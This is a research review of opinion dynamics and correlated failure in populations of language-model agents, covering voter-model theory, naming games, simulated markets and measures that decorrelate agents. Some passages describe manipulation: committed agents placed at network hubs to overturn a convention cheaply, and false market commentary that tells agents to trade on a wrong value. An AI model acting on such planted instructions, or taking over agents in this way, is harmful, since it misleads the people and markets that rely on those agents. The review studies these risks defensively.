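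Sparse links have a larger effect when agents need more than one dissenting contact to change their minds. If agents check two others and switch only if both disagree, as in the earlier rule, the threshold for a/h is 0.25 in a large well-mixed population. For agents with five random contacts each, *Analytical and numerical study of the non-linear noisy voter model* (Peralta, Carro and colleagues, 2018) gives a lower threshold, 0.1125 from a pair approximation and about 0.114 from simulations. At an a/h of 0.15, the same agents would keep a majority if they were well mixed but stay near an even split on the sparse network. The approximation was less accurate on a very uneven network, where it predicted 0.120 and the simulations gave 0.157.

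The two options are equivalent, so no network favours either in the long run. In Kirman's model, the slowest-fading part of each fluctuation also lasts 1/(2a) on any network. On an uneven network, though, another part fades much sooner. Carro and colleagues suggest that an observer who sees only the totals could detect the unevenness from this faster fading.

### How eight models revise a stated probability

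Language models do have preferences, and *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) measures how those preferences affect each exchange. It tests a classical theory in which an agent's opinion is a number, such as the probability it gives to a claim, and each agent moves to a weighted average of its own number and its neighbours'. The voter model is closely related, since an agent that copies a neighbour half the time moves halfway toward it on average.

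The experiment used eight open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters and 45 claims: 15 true, 15 false but widely believed, and 15 uncertain. Each prompt presented a probability as the model's own earlier answer, gave another participant's estimate and asked for an updated answer. Dhayalkar used seven starting probabilities, seven estimates from the other participant and four wordings. Including control prompts that only asked the model to reconsider, there were 73,080 measurements. Dhayalkar calculated each answer from the probabilities the model assigned to the possible numbers, so random draws didn't affect the results.

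The *realized weight* expresses how far an agent moves toward the other's estimate:

(new probability − old probability) / (other's estimate − old probability).

Suppose an agent gives a claim a 20% chance of being true and hears another agent's estimate of 80%. If it moves to 50%, the weight is 30/60, or 0.5. If it moves to 86%, the weight is 1.1, because it has overshot the other agent's estimate. If it falls to 14%, the weight is −0.1, because it has moved away.

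Classical theory makes three assumptions, and all eight models violated them:

- **Agents average.** The new probability should lie between the two old ones, but 22% to 68% of the answers, depending on the model, fell outside that range.
- **The mean is conserved.** If two agents hear each other's estimates, their average should stay the same, as the expected share does in the voter model. It moved by between 7 and 25 percentage points on average.
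- **Wording makes no difference.** For most models, the weight changed when the other participant sounded certain or unsure, even though the estimate was the same.

The first violation is partly a result of the set-up. The prompts attributed to the models probabilities they might never have given, and many models changed their answers when simply asked to reconsider. When Dhayalkar counted only answers that left the range in the opposite direction to this change, the share fell to between 4% and 38%. For Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 41% to 4%. The same problem affects the negative weights, which occurred in 5% to 24% of the cases where the two estimates differed by at least 30 points. Dhayalkar interprets them as a sign that agents actively move away from their peers. But a model that appears to have given a myth a 50% chance of being true may drop to 10% whatever its peer's estimate, and if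 that estimate is 80%, the weight will be negative.

### Agreeing on a false claim

Small shifts in the mean can add up. If each round of conversation raises the average probability that agents assign to a claim by two percentage points, a population that starts at 30% will approach certainty after 35 rounds. If the claim is false, starting from a lower probability only delays the error. In practice, the shift also depends on the claim and on the agents' current probabilities, so a population can settle at any average probability.

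To see where large populations would end up, Dhayalkar turned each model's measured responses into a rule that calculates an agent's new probability from its old one and a neighbour's. The simulations applied these rules to 10,000 agents, each hearing from one random neighbour per round for 30 rounds. They covered 27 networks, several starting averages and four of the claims. The two false claims were that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and that humans use only 10% of their brains.

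The table shows how many percentage points two agents' average moved in a single exchange, and whether simulated populations came to believe the false claims.

| Model | Shift on true claims | Shift on false claims | Believed the false claims? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | +22.9 | +24.8 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | +10.0 | +9.6 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5 3B | +0.3 | −7.0 | No |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +6.9 | −2.5 | In 83% of runs |
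| Gemma 3 4B | +10.2 | −1.5 | In 88% of runs |
| Gemma 2 9B | +10.7 | −4.0 | No |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +18.7 | −8.8 | No |
| Mistral 7B | +5.0 | −8.4 | No |

The two smallest models moved upward about equally on true and false claims, so their agents were agreeing regardless of the facts. The results for Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B are harder to explain, because their average shift on false claims was slightly negative. But that average covers 15 false claims and every combination of starting probabilities, while the populations discussed only two of those claims, and many of the combinations soon stopped occurring. A model's average shift is therefore an unreliable guide to how its population will behave when the average is close to zero.

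The network made almost no difference to the final average. Dhayalkar measured each network by its average number of contacts per agent and its *algebraic connectivity*, which is zero if the network is in separate pieces and rises as it becomes better connected. Together, these two measures explained essentially none of the variation in the final average beyond what other factors explained. Wording mattered far more. Populations of Gemma 3 4B ended at an average of 81% across the claims when agents stated their estimates plainly, and at 48% when they sounded certain.

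Live agents behaved similarly in groups of 12. Changing the network moved a model's final probability for the false claims by at most 11 points, while changing the model moved it by up to 82. On those claims, groups of Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B finished at 73% and 79%, and groups of Llama 3.1 8B at 14%. Classical averaging predicted the individual moves of Qwen2.5 3B agents fairly well but got the group's direction wrong on a false claim. It predicted that the group's probability would rise toward its starting average, but the probability fell.

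### Naming games on four networks

Passaro and colleagues used the naming game and reached a different conclusion about networks. They took word probabilities from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4 for 11 pairs of words, and compared four networks. In one, every agent could meet every other. In the sparsest, each agent had four fixed contacts chosen at random. In the other two, every agent had at least four contacts and some had more. With 10,000 agents, the average number of contacts was 8.6 in the more uneven of these two networks and 4.8 in the more even one.

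Sparse networks slowed agreement for three of the four models. With four contacts each, QwQ agents took between 1.3 and 12.2 times as long to agree as in a well-mixed population, depending on the pair of words. With 16 contacts each, they took at most 1.8 times as long for any pair. Llama agents showed no consistent pattern, and for three pairs of words they agreed fastest on the sparsest network.

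The network seldom changed which word won. Of the 44 combinations of model and word pair, 42 reached consensus in every run, and in 40 of those the same word won most runs on every network and at every population size. Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. When any two agents could meet, they almost always settled on "she" rather than "he", but with four contacts each they chose "he" in 71% of runs with 1,000 agents and in all runs with 100,000. "Tall" and "short" showed a similar reversal. Chance can't explain these reversals, since both became more reliable in larger populations. They may occur because GPT-4o's preference depends on an agent's recent encounters, which differ when an agent keeps meeting the same four partners instead of new ones.

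The two remaining combinations show that fixed partners can also determine whether agents agree at all. Llama agents never settled on "young" or "old" in well-mixed populations of 1,000 or more, but always did when each had four contacts, typically within 80 rounds. Even 200 agents choosing between "more" and "less" needed an average of 188,700 rounds when well mixed, compared with 87 when each had four contacts.

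To find out why, Passaro and colleagues reshuffled all the links before every interaction, so each agent kept the same number of contacts but had no lasting partners. The large Llama populations then never agreed on either pair. A theory that tracks only overall fractions can't predict this, because it makes no distinction between a network with four contacts per agent and a well-mixed population. The difference comes from agreement between lasting neighbours, which pair approximations are meant to capture in simpler models.

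Keeping the same partners usually slows agreement. Among the 42 combinations that always reached consensus, reshuffling partners made agreement faster in 31 and slower in three. Fixed contacts allow small groups to settle on a word that the rest of the population doesn't use, and resolving these local differences takes time.

### Where committed agents sit

Passaro and colleagues started populations of 10,000 agents in agreement on one word, then committed some of them to producing only the other. They looked for the smallest committed share that overturned the first word in at least half the runs. The table gives the median of this share across models and words.

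| Position of committed agents | More uneven network | More even network |
|---|---|---|
| Best-connected agents (hubs) | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Random | 16.0% | 12.8% |
| Least-connected agents | 34.9% | 15.4% |

An attacker who took over the hubs of the more uneven network would therefore need about a sixth as many agents as one who took over agents at random. The attacker needs no false evidence or hidden instructions, because the committed agents only have to keep repeating a word.

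The three medians on each network are much closer together if we measure them as shares of contacts instead of shares of agents. On the more uneven network, the best-connected 2.5% of agents have about 55 contacts each, or about 16% of all contacts. A random 16% of agents also have about 16% of contacts, and so do the least-connected 35%. On the more even network, all three medians correspond to about 13% of contacts. Committed agents therefore seem to have influence in proportion to their number of contacts, as agents do in the voter model on an uneven network.

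This rule describes only typical cases, because individual thresholds varied widely. For six pairs of words, between 1 and 32 committed agents among the 10,000 Llama agents were enough to overturn the word that the population liked less. In seven cases, every agent had to be committed. Llama agents that all started with "her" or "short" abandoned the word even when none were committed, so those conventions had no threshold.

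Well-mixed populations were often harder to overturn than networked ones. When committed agents were placed at random, they had to make up a median of 29% of a well-mixed population to replace the word that Phi-4 agents preferred, but only 13% when each agent had four contacts. For Llama agents, the share was lower in the well-mixed population (24%) than in the networked one (31%). The well-mixed population required the larger share in five of the eight combinations of model and direction, so a test on a well-mixed population may overstate how secure a networked one is.

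### How far the two papers disagree

The papers' titles contradict each other more than their results do. In classical averaging, algebraic connectivity predicts how fast agents agree. If their influence is balanced, they end at their starting average on any connected network. Dhayalkar tested whether connectivity predicted where populations ended, and under classical theory it would not. The result that does conflict with the theory is that the populations ended somewhere other than their starting average. Passaro and colleagues found the clearest effect on how quickly populations settled, which Dhayalkar did not measure.

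The two papers largely agree on how the network affects which answer wins. The model mattered much more than the network in Dhayalkar's populations, and the network changed the winner in only two of the 42 naming-game cases.

They seem to differ most about committed agents. Dhayalkar found that making up to 10% of agents permanently 95% sure of a claim moved the population's average by at most 15 points, although consensus became much rarer. But 10% is below the median of 16% that Passaro and colleagues found for random positions on their more uneven network, and Dhayalkar did not compare hubs with other positions. Unlike the probability task, the naming game also rewards agents for matching. The fall in consensus may partly reflect Dhayalkar's definition, which counted a population as agreeing if the standard deviation of its probabilities was below 0.12. If the committed tenth of agents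 are at 95% and all the others agree on 10%, the standard deviation across the population is about 0.26.

Both sets of large simulations used fitted rules in place of live agents. These rules matched small live populations reasonably well, but they leave out most of what agents might tell one another. Dhayalkar's simulated agents exchange only a number, and those of Passaro and colleagues only a word. The models are also small or old by the standards of late 2026. Newer ones that follow weak majorities more reliably could have quite different tipping points.

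Live debates suggest that the network matters more when it separates agents by opinion. Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026), in *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, had 100 agents argue about whether a ship remains the same ship after all its parts have been replaced. They varied the share of links between agents with the same initial view. In one set of runs, 90 agents began by strongly disagreeing that it was the same ship and ten by strongly agreeing. When links ran only between the two camps, most Llama 3.2 3B agents came to agree. When more of the links ran within each camp, most still disagreed. Gemma 3 4B agents barely changed their opinions on any network.

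Cau and colleagues then told each agent how opinions were distributed among its contacts, which changed the effect of the network for both models. The Llama minority now won over the population on every network except the one with completely separate camps. Gemma agents began to change their opinions too, but their minority of ten grew substantially only when all links ran between the camps. The study used only two small models and one network for each level of separation, so the exact pattern may not hold elsewhere. But the links were the same in both conditions, so the difference came from what the agents were told about their contacts' opinions.

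## What happens when AI agents trade in simulated markets?

In simulated markets, language models have mostly ignored one another's trades, but they can still trade in the same direction at the same time because they read the same material. The evidence comes from laboratory-style experiments, simulations and theory, not from observing language models trade in a real market.

### Private signals and visible trades

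In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, US Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated an earlier herding experiment with language models in place of people. Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino had run the original in London with 32 finance professionals in four groups of eight.

The traders deal in one asset, which is worth either 0 or 100 with equal probability. Each trader can receive a private signal, white or blue. If the asset is worth 100, the signal is white 70% of the time, and if it is worth 0, the signal is blue 70% of the time. In each of eight rounds, every trader states whether it would buy, sell or stay out if it saw white, and likewise for blue. A computer then picks one trader, shows it a signal and carries out its decision. The others see the trade and the new price, but not the signal.

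Traders commit to a choice for each colour, so the experimenters can see whether the signal affects what they do. A trader that would buy on white and sell on blue is following its own information. If a trader would make the same trade on either colour, it is ignoring that information, and it is herding if the trade matches the majority of earlier trades or being a contrarian if the trade goes against them.

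Whether herding is profitable depends on how the price moves. In one version of the experiment, the price adjusts fully to the information in each trade, so traders should always follow their own signals. In another, the program that sets the price treats most trades as uninformative, so it adjusts the price too little. After several purchases, the asset may then be so underpriced that a trader should buy even on a blue signal.

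| Decision | People, full adjustment | Models, full adjustment | People, slow adjustment | Models, slow adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the signal on both colours | 45.7% | 61.0% | 50.9% | 97.4% |
| Follows it on one colour, stays out on the other | 19.6% | 29.5% | 20.1% | 2.6% |
| Makes the same trade on either colour | 19.0% | 9.4% | 12.0% | 0% |
| – of which herding | about 4.9% | 0% | about 6.2% | 0% |
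| Stays out on either colour | 12.3% | 0.1% | 16.5% | 0% |
| Trades against the signal on both colours | 3.4% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |

The model results are averages over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro, all released by early 2025. None of them herded in either version or when the price was fixed at 50, although herding would have been the better choice in 38% of the fixed-price decisions.

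The difference between AI agents and people is smaller than it may sound. The original study did not report exactly how often people herded, so Hansen and Lee (2026) ran a simulation in a later draft of the paper and estimated that it was in only 5% to 6% of decisions. More often, people departed from their signals by staying out of the market.

### Why the models ignored the crowd

In nearly two-thirds of the explanations the models gave for their choices, they worked out the asset's value from the signal alone. In one round with slow adjustment, for example, there had been four purchases and one sale, and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 put the value at 70 with a white signal and 30 with a blue one, so it chose to buy on white and sell on blue. But the earlier trades, most of which came from informed traders, already implied a 92% chance that the asset was worth 100. A white signal would raise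 that to 96%, and a blue one would lower it only to 83%, so buying at 62 was the better choice with either signal.

The same neglect made some models contrarian. After a run of sales had pushed the price down to about 15.5, some agents chose to buy even on a blue signal, because that signal alone implied a value of 30. They failed to infer from the sales that several other traders had probably seen blue too.

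Llama 3 mentioned earlier trades or the market's trend in 31% to 67% of its explanations, depending on the version, but still followed its own signal almost every time, so neglect of that information does not explain every case. Hansen and Lee also promised the models a million pounds for each unit of profit, and separately told them to act like a typical person driven partly by greed and fear, but neither change made them herd much.

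Differences between the tasks may explain why these results seem to conflict with the strong majority-following that De Marzo and colleagues measured, even though Claude 3.5 Sonnet took part in both experiments. De Marzo's agents chose between meaningless letters and knew only the others' opinions, while Hansen and Lee's agents had a signal of known accuracy, a price and a simple calculation that gave them an answer. A model's tendency to copy therefore seems to depend on what else it can use to decide, and a majority force measured in one task may not apply to another.

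### When the models did herd

The models often herded when instructed to. Whenever herding was the most profitable choice, Hansen and Lee added a line to the prompt stating that it was optimal to follow the herd, whatever the signal. With slow adjustment, the models herded in 47% of decisions, although herding was the most profitable choice in 82%. Claude 3.5 and Llama 3 herded in 75% of decisions, and Nova Pro never did. The models' average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15.0 units of the experiment's currency. Because the prompt included the best strategy, the result shows that most of the models will herd on instruction, but not that they would discover the strategy while seeking profit.

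The agents also herded when the colours were misleading. With red for good news and green for bad, herding made up about 9% of decisions in the slow-adjustment version, mainly because of Llama 3. Claude 3.5 instead traded against its signal every time, selling on good news and buying on bad. This is a small example of a common-cause failure, since the same confusing label caused the same error in every copy. Claude 3.7, the most advanced of the four models, was not misled by the colours.

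To see how such behaviour might affect prices, Hansen and Lee simulated 100 rounds of trading using the decision rates from the experiments. When prices adjusted slowly, they approached the true value faster among the models than among people, and usually even faster when the models had been told when to herd. But in a few of those runs, the first traders had wrong signals and the rest followed them, leaving the price almost 100 points from the true value.

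Another experiment also suggests that models may be less prone to bubbles. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) tested them in a type of market known to produce bubbles and crashes when people trade in it. According to Hansen and Lee, the models tended to keep prices near the asset's true value. They could do this easily because their instructions included the expected dividends and interest rate needed to calculate that value.

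Hansen and Lee's herding experiment draws each trader's signal separately, which rules out one of the main ways that copies of a model could fail together. If 101 traders each follow a separate signal that is right 70% of the time, a majority will trade in the wrong direction about one time in 77,000, but if they all follow the same signal, they will all be wrong 30% of the time. Hansen and Lee acknowledge that if traders use AI to interpret the news, which amounts to deciding whether a signal is white or blue, their signals could become more alike.

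### Do better models trade more alike?

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, looked for responses that different models share. They divide each trade into two parts:

trade = k × (true value − price) + residual,

where k is the trader's sensitivity to the gap between value and price. If an asset is worth 120 and trades at 100, traders who respond to the gap will all buy, and their agreement moves the price to where it should be. The residual contains everything else, such as a reaction to a recent price trend. Correlated residuals can push the price away from its true value.

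Seven models each responded to 64 scenarios that varied the gap, the recent trend, volatility and analysts' views. Ross and colleagues averaged five responses per scenario, subtracted the part that the gap explained and correlated the residuals for all 21 pairs of models. Pairs with higher average capability had more strongly correlated residuals.

They measured capability by ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and separately by scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Capability and a shared provider together explained 47.5% of the variation between pairs with the Arena ratings and 58.0% with MMLU-Pro. Nearly all of this came from capability, since sharing a provider made no significant difference.

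This correlation limits how much a mixture of models can help. Ross and colleagues use the formula for the variance of an average of correlated agents to estimate that the variance of the average residual can't fall below 0.010, compared with 0.021 for a single model. These figures imply an average correlation of about 0.48, so averaging any number of such models would reduce the variance by at most as much as averaging 2.1 independent ones. Eight models would bring it down to about 0.011.

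The link with capability is less certain than the statistics suggest. Each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs are not independent. A single unusual model could shift more than a quarter of the data, and a significance test that treats the pairs as independent will overstate the evidence. The two measures of capability can also rank models differently. GPT-5.4-nano has the third-highest Arena rating of the eight models listed in the paper but the second-lowest MMLU-Pro score.

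Weaker models may also have lower correlations simply because their answers are less consistent. If random variation made up half the variance of each model's residuals, two models with identical underlying tendencies would have a correlation of only 0.5. Averaging five responses reduces this problem but may not remove it.

The result for providers is even weaker. The eight listed models come from four companies, two from each, so any seven of them include only three pairs from the same company. With so few pairs, a real effect could easily go undetected.

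The residuals also aren't necessarily errors. They include reactions to trends and analysts' views, and two good traders might sensibly react to these in the same way. Still, a link between capability and similarity is plausible. Kim and colleagues found one, as did Goel and colleagues, using questions with known answers and many more models.

### When agreement improves prices

Agreement among traders is useful when they have accurate information. Ross and colleagues simulated 100-round markets in which an asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 after a third of the rounds and fell to 90 after two-thirds. Each market contained copies of one model and *noise traders*, who here bought and sold at random. The copies saw recent prices, their own cash and holdings, and a rough estimate of the true value. After each round, the price moved in proportion to purchases minus sales.

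For all three models tested, the price stayed closer to the true value as models replaced noise traders. When the market consisted entirely of models, the average error was 1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, 1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the most capable model did worst. Ross and colleagues attribute the ranking to k, which was 1.51 for the Gemini model and 1.15 for Sonnet, meaning that Sonnet traded more cautiously. This explanation is plausible, but three models are too few to test it well.

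The agents in these runs also shared an influence unrelated to the models' training. They all started with similar cash and holdings, so they tended to reach their trading limits at about the same time. Ross and colleagues consider this the main source of residual correlation across model families in their simulated market. Real firms could differ much more in their cash and holdings.

### Eight false comments

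Ross and colleagues then gave every agent eight pieces of market commentary in each round. When the comments were generic and pointed in different directions, the models still kept the price closer to its true value than noise traders did. When all eight claimed that the estimate of the true value was 25% to 30% too high, adding models made the price less accurate. With only models in the market, the average error was five to seven times as large as with only noise traders.

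Suppose the true value is 120 and the price is 100. An agent that believed the false comments would put the value in the 90s and sell when it should buy. With the mixed comments, every trade the models made pushed the price toward the true value. With the false ones, only 68% of Gemini's trades did, along with 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's. These figures are near one half, perhaps because the price settled around the false value, where the agents would have both bought and sold.

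The false comments also told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment may measure how readily models obey instructions hidden in what they read as much as how well they judge information. The comments were unanimous and repeated in every round, which is extreme even for a market panic.

Another weakness is that agents shared their commentary in both conditions, so the experiment changed the content of the comments but not how many agents read the same ones. To isolate the effect of sharing, it would need another condition in which some agents read false comments that the estimate was too high and others read false comments that it was too low. If the agents' errors then cancelled out, sharing would be the main problem.

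The evidence for the paper's title is also indirect. Each simulated market contained only one family of models, so the correlations between different models in the 64 scenarios did not affect the market results. Ross and colleagues did not vary the number of agents either, although their theory is about what happens as that number grows. They ran each condition five times in the market without commentary and three times in the market with it. An error five to seven times as large is unlikely to be due to chance, but smaller differences between the models could be.

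### Reading the same documents

Many LLM agents search for relevant documents before they answer, a method called *retrieval-augmented generation*. In *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Song (2026) varied only the proportion of these documents that trading agents had in common. The agents traded cryptocurrency using identical market data and fixed risk limits, and they could not communicate.

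The average correlation between the agents' actions was 0.04 when they shared no documents and 0.41 when they shared all of them. With 100 agents, this increase would reduce the number of effectively independent agents from about 20 to 2.4 and make the variance of their average action about eight times as large. The agents' combined position also became more volatile, while their average profits did not systematically improve.

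Song calls this herding, but the agents could not see one another's trades, so by Hansen and Lee's definition none of them herded. The shared documents were a common cause of the correlation. Correlation was low without them, which suggests that identical market data alone did little to align the agents. However, the tests were *backtests*, which replay past prices, so the agents' trades could not move the market as they would in reality.

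### Two theories of AI-dominated markets

Two papers from April 2026 offer theories of how markets might behave if AI systems did much of the trading. They start from different assumptions but give similar warnings.

*Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (Meng and Chen, 2026) assumes that AI investors' signals contain a shared error as well as individual ones. It also assumes that a wrong price can change an asset's real value, for instance because a company has to pay more to borrow after its shares fall. Finally, it assumes that people who rely on AI gradually lose the skill to judge investments themselves, which makes it hard to stop relying on it.

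The feedback from prices to values is what amplifies losses. If a fraction r of each pricing error comes back as a further error, the total grows to

1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1−r)

times the original. Without this feedback, r is zero, and shared errors make prices more volatile but are not amplified. Meng and Chen estimate that r is between 0.15 and 0.35, which would make losses in extreme events 18% to 54% larger. Their model also predicts that markets can be calmer than usual in ordinary times, so falling volatility would not show that the danger had receded.

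Those percentages depend heavily on the assumptions. The estimates use holdings that US institutional investors reported between 2013 and 2024, and most of that period came before LLM agents. Meng and Chen estimate that about 70% of institutions use AI, based on trends in how similar investors have become. This is partly circular, because the theory is supposed to explain that similarity. In their formula, r also rises when trades move prices less. They describe such a market as thinner, but economists would normally call it deeper and expect it to absorb shocks more easily.

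In *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets*, Qiu and Han (2026) instead assume that AI agents convert market data into similar internal features. Such agents may still disagree. For example, two agents might both reduce the market to its recent trend and trading volume, with one treating high volume as good news and the other as bad. But if the danger is that investors have borrowed too much, both will miss it.

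Qiu and Han expect this similarity to produce smooth price trends at first. The agents would then estimate that risk is low and build up large positions, until a shock made them all sell at once. They also expect the danger to begin before the agents become identical, once their features are similar enough. To test this, they propose comparing two populations of agents whose forecasts are equally varied in calm markets, with similar features in only one population. They have not reported results from these simulations, so the threshold is still a conjecture. They do prove an upper limit on how far forecasts can differ, which gets tighter as the features become more similar. Under a tighter limit, forecasts can converge in a crisis but do not have to.

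### Moving together without copying

Hansen and Lee tested for contagion and found almost none unless they prompted it or used misleading colours. Song, and Ross and colleagues, studied common causes and found that they can be strong. Both findings can hold because traders who ignore one another can still respond in the same way to the same document. In the earlier example of a million traders with a shared signal, the swings would have been just as large without any copying.

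In a real market, agents may influence one another even if they ignore individual trades, because trades move the price, which every agent reads. Suppose copies of a model tend to sell after the price has been falling. If some of them sell because of a false report, the price drops, and copies that never saw the report may then sell too. Song's backtests could not capture this effect because they used historical prices, which the agents' trades could not change. Trades did move the price in the market that Ross and colleagues simulated, but every agent read the false commentary, so the simulation could not show the error spreading to copies that had not seen it.

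## Which measures make agents less likely to fail together?

Agents can fail together because they copy one another, because they share a model or a source of information, or because one event triggers the same rule in all of them at once. A measure against one cause may do nothing about the others. Most of the evidence on such measures comes from simulations and small experiments, and regulators have so far studied them more than they have adopted them.

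### Limiting what agents can copy

The simplest measure against contagion is to collect every agent's answer before any of them sees another's. In the voter model, if 100 agents start with independent errors, those errors have a correlation of about 0.18 after each agent has updated ten times. A vote taken then would vary as much as a vote among about five independent agents, while a vote on the first answers would combine 100 independent ones.

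Voting before discussion helps even more when agents follow the majority and share a preference, because discussion can then turn a correct majority into a wrong one. But agents who vote first can't use what the others know, and Hansen and Lee's traders missed profits by ignoring informative trades. An early vote also doesn't correct errors that the agents already share, which is why averaging thirty copies' estimates in the Fermi study helped so little.

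If agents have to communicate, designers can limit how much each one sees. In Kirman's model with 200 traders who look at one another once a day and change their minds on their own every 1,000 days, halving the rate at which they look lowers the correlation between their opinions from 0.71 to 0.56. But sparse contacts can make a population easier to manipulate, as Passaro and colleagues found with Phi-4 agents.

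Partly limiting what agents can see of each other may not be enough. At the Atlanta Fed's May 2026 panel *How Will AI Transform Financial Markets?*, the venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky described simulations in which trading agents synchronised very quickly even when they could see only a little of what the others were doing. He gave few details, so it is hard to judge how far this applies to other markets.

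Slowing the agents down gives people time to find an error but doesn't make the error less likely to spread. In the voter model, agents that update half as often take twice as long to reach consensus, and each answer's chance of winning stays the same. Staggering the agents' updates matters more when they respond to a shared count. For example, adding contrarians steadies a population only if the contrarians don't all respond at the same moment.

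### Different models or different information?

The usual advice for preventing failures with a common cause is to use several models. Hariom Tatsat, who works on AI risk at Barclays, told the Atlanta Fed panel that this was a "no-brainer" for high-stakes uses. The benefit is limited because models from different makers also make many of the same errors. With the correlations from *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, any number of copies of one model would be equivalent to at most 1.25 independent agents (1/0.80), and any number of different models to at most 2.4 (1/0.42).

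Giving agents different information had a larger effect in the few experiments that tried it. When Song's trading agents shared no documents, the correlation between their actions was 0.04, which would put the same limit at 25. The comparison is rough because the experiments measured different things. Separate sources must also be accurate, because agents that each read a different bad report may be less correlated but wrong more often.

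Thierry Foucault, a finance professor at HEC Paris, questioned whether AI must increase herding. He told the Atlanta Fed panel that one online marketplace offers more than 4,000 alternative data sets, so fund managers who run the same algorithm could still get different signals. This was an opinion, not a research finding, and it assumes that managers choose different data, which they may not do if a few data sets turn out to be the most profitable. Foucault also pointed out that trading algorithms generate market data, which other algorithms then learn from. That could cause herding even among managers who buy different data sets.

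### An AI adviser for every client

Agents with different models and sources can still sell together if they follow the same rule. Suppose 100 funds each sell when the market has fallen by a set amount, and each sale lowers the market by another 0.05 percentage points. If every fund's threshold is 5%, a 5% fall becomes a 10% fall. If the thresholds range evenly from 0% to 20%, a 5% fall triggers 25 sales, which trigger a few more, and the fall ends at about 6.7%. However, a 4% fall, which triggers no sales under the common threshold, becomes a 5.3% fall. Varying the thresholds therefore makes waves of selling smaller but more frequent.

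Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, tested this measure and several others in a simulation of AI wealth management. About 3,000 clients each have an agent that invests in 20 large US companies and cash. Every trading day, each agent goes through four steps:

- **View.** It estimates how each share will perform.
- **Allocation.** If the client talks to it that day, it adjusts the portfolio it is aiming for. Clients are more likely to do so after a large market move.
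- **Risk check.** Half the agents have a *volatility target*, which makes them hold fewer shares when prices have been swinging more. Three in ten have a *drawdown rule*, which halves the client's shareholdings after a loss of more than 15% from their peak.
- **Trading.** It buys or sells whatever is needed, immediately.

The underlying returns come from those companies' real daily returns between 1990 and 2022, and the agents' trades move prices further. Kohli assumes this effect grows with the square root of the amount traded, as studies of real markets have found, so selling four times as much moves the price twice as far. The effect fades as other investors absorb the orders.

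The main outcome is *tail liquidation*, the fall in the overall market that the agents' own trading causes in the worst 1% of five-day periods. It was 0.62% when agents held 1% of the market, 1.41% at 5% and 2.16% at 15%. These levels are uncertain, because the result was 1.95% rather than 1.41% in another set of runs where agents held 5%. The comparisons between measures are more reliable, because each pair of runs used the same clients, views and underlying returns.

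### Views worth two investors

The agents' views in the simulation are highly correlated. Kohli assumes that 40% of the variance in an agent's view is specific to the client and the other 60% comes from the model. Of the model's share, 52% is specific to one provider and 48% is common to all providers, a figure based on the limit that Ross and colleagues estimated.

Two clients use the same provider with a probability equal to the sum of the squared market shares. This is 0.66 if one provider has 80.5% of the market, as it did of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026. The correlation between two agents' views is then

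0.6 × (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66) = 0.49,

so any number of clients is equivalent to about 2.0 independent investors. With the more even market shares found among businesses that buy access to models, the figure is 2.7. Even with an unlimited number of equal providers, it would be only 3.5. Chatbot use is a rough guide to who will manage people's savings, but none of these figures is large.

### What reduced the selling

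The table shows how each measure changed tail liquidation when agents held 5% of the market. The brackets give 95% margins of error.

| Measure | Change in tail liquidation |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | 0% (±5) |
| Views that depend more on the client | +6% (±3) |
| Large random changes to each agent's views | +12% (±4) |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% (±6) |
| Participation breaker | −35% (±4) |
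| Varied risk rules | −52% (±6) |
| Spread trades, breaker and varied rules together | −63% (±4) |

Varying the risk rules means giving agents different volatility targets, different loss thresholds and risk estimates based on different periods of past data. When the agents' combined trading exceeds 20% of normal daily volume, the *participation breaker* limits it to 10%. The breaker took effect on 14.6% of days when used alone, but on only 0.7% when combined with the other two measures, because the agents rarely tried to trade so much at once.

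The effects of the three measures overlap. If they had been independent, the measures together would have cut tail liquidation by 76%. Varying the rules alone achieved most of the reduction.

Adding randomness to the views made matters worse, although randomness can help identical agents make different choices. The agents traded about 11 times as much as before, which cost clients the equivalent of 2.26 percentage points of return a year, and they still obeyed the same risk rules.

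The best measure also depended on the rule that caused the selling. In the full simulation, spreading trades reduced tail liquidation by 19% when all agents had volatility targets and by 34% when they all had drawdown rules. Varying the rules reduced it by 65% with volatility targets, but by only 8% (±12) with drawdown rules. Kohli's simple equations had wrongly suggested that spreading trades would help mainly with volatility targets, because slower selling makes prices look less volatile.

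Kohli explains that volatility targets mostly respond to real market turbulence, which every agent sees no matter how slowly it trades. Drawdown rules produce large sales that push other clients past their own loss limits, so selling more slowly triggers fewer further sales. Clients with drawdown rules already hold different proportions of shares, so they reach the 15% limit at different times.

Part of the benefit of slow trading could come from how Kohli measures tail liquidation, because a sale that takes ten days has only part of its effect within a five-day period. But this doesn't explain the main result, which counts price falls of any length. When Kohli replayed seven past market crises with agents holding 10% of the market, the three measures together reduced the largest price fall that the agents caused by an average of 62%.

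In the replays, such agents were more dangerous in the fast crash of 2020 than in the slower crisis of 2008. They deepened the 39.7% fall of 2020 by 8.6 percentage points, or by 2.5 (±2.6) with the three measures. In 2008, they sold early and began buying again before the lowest point, so the low was slightly higher than it would have been without them.

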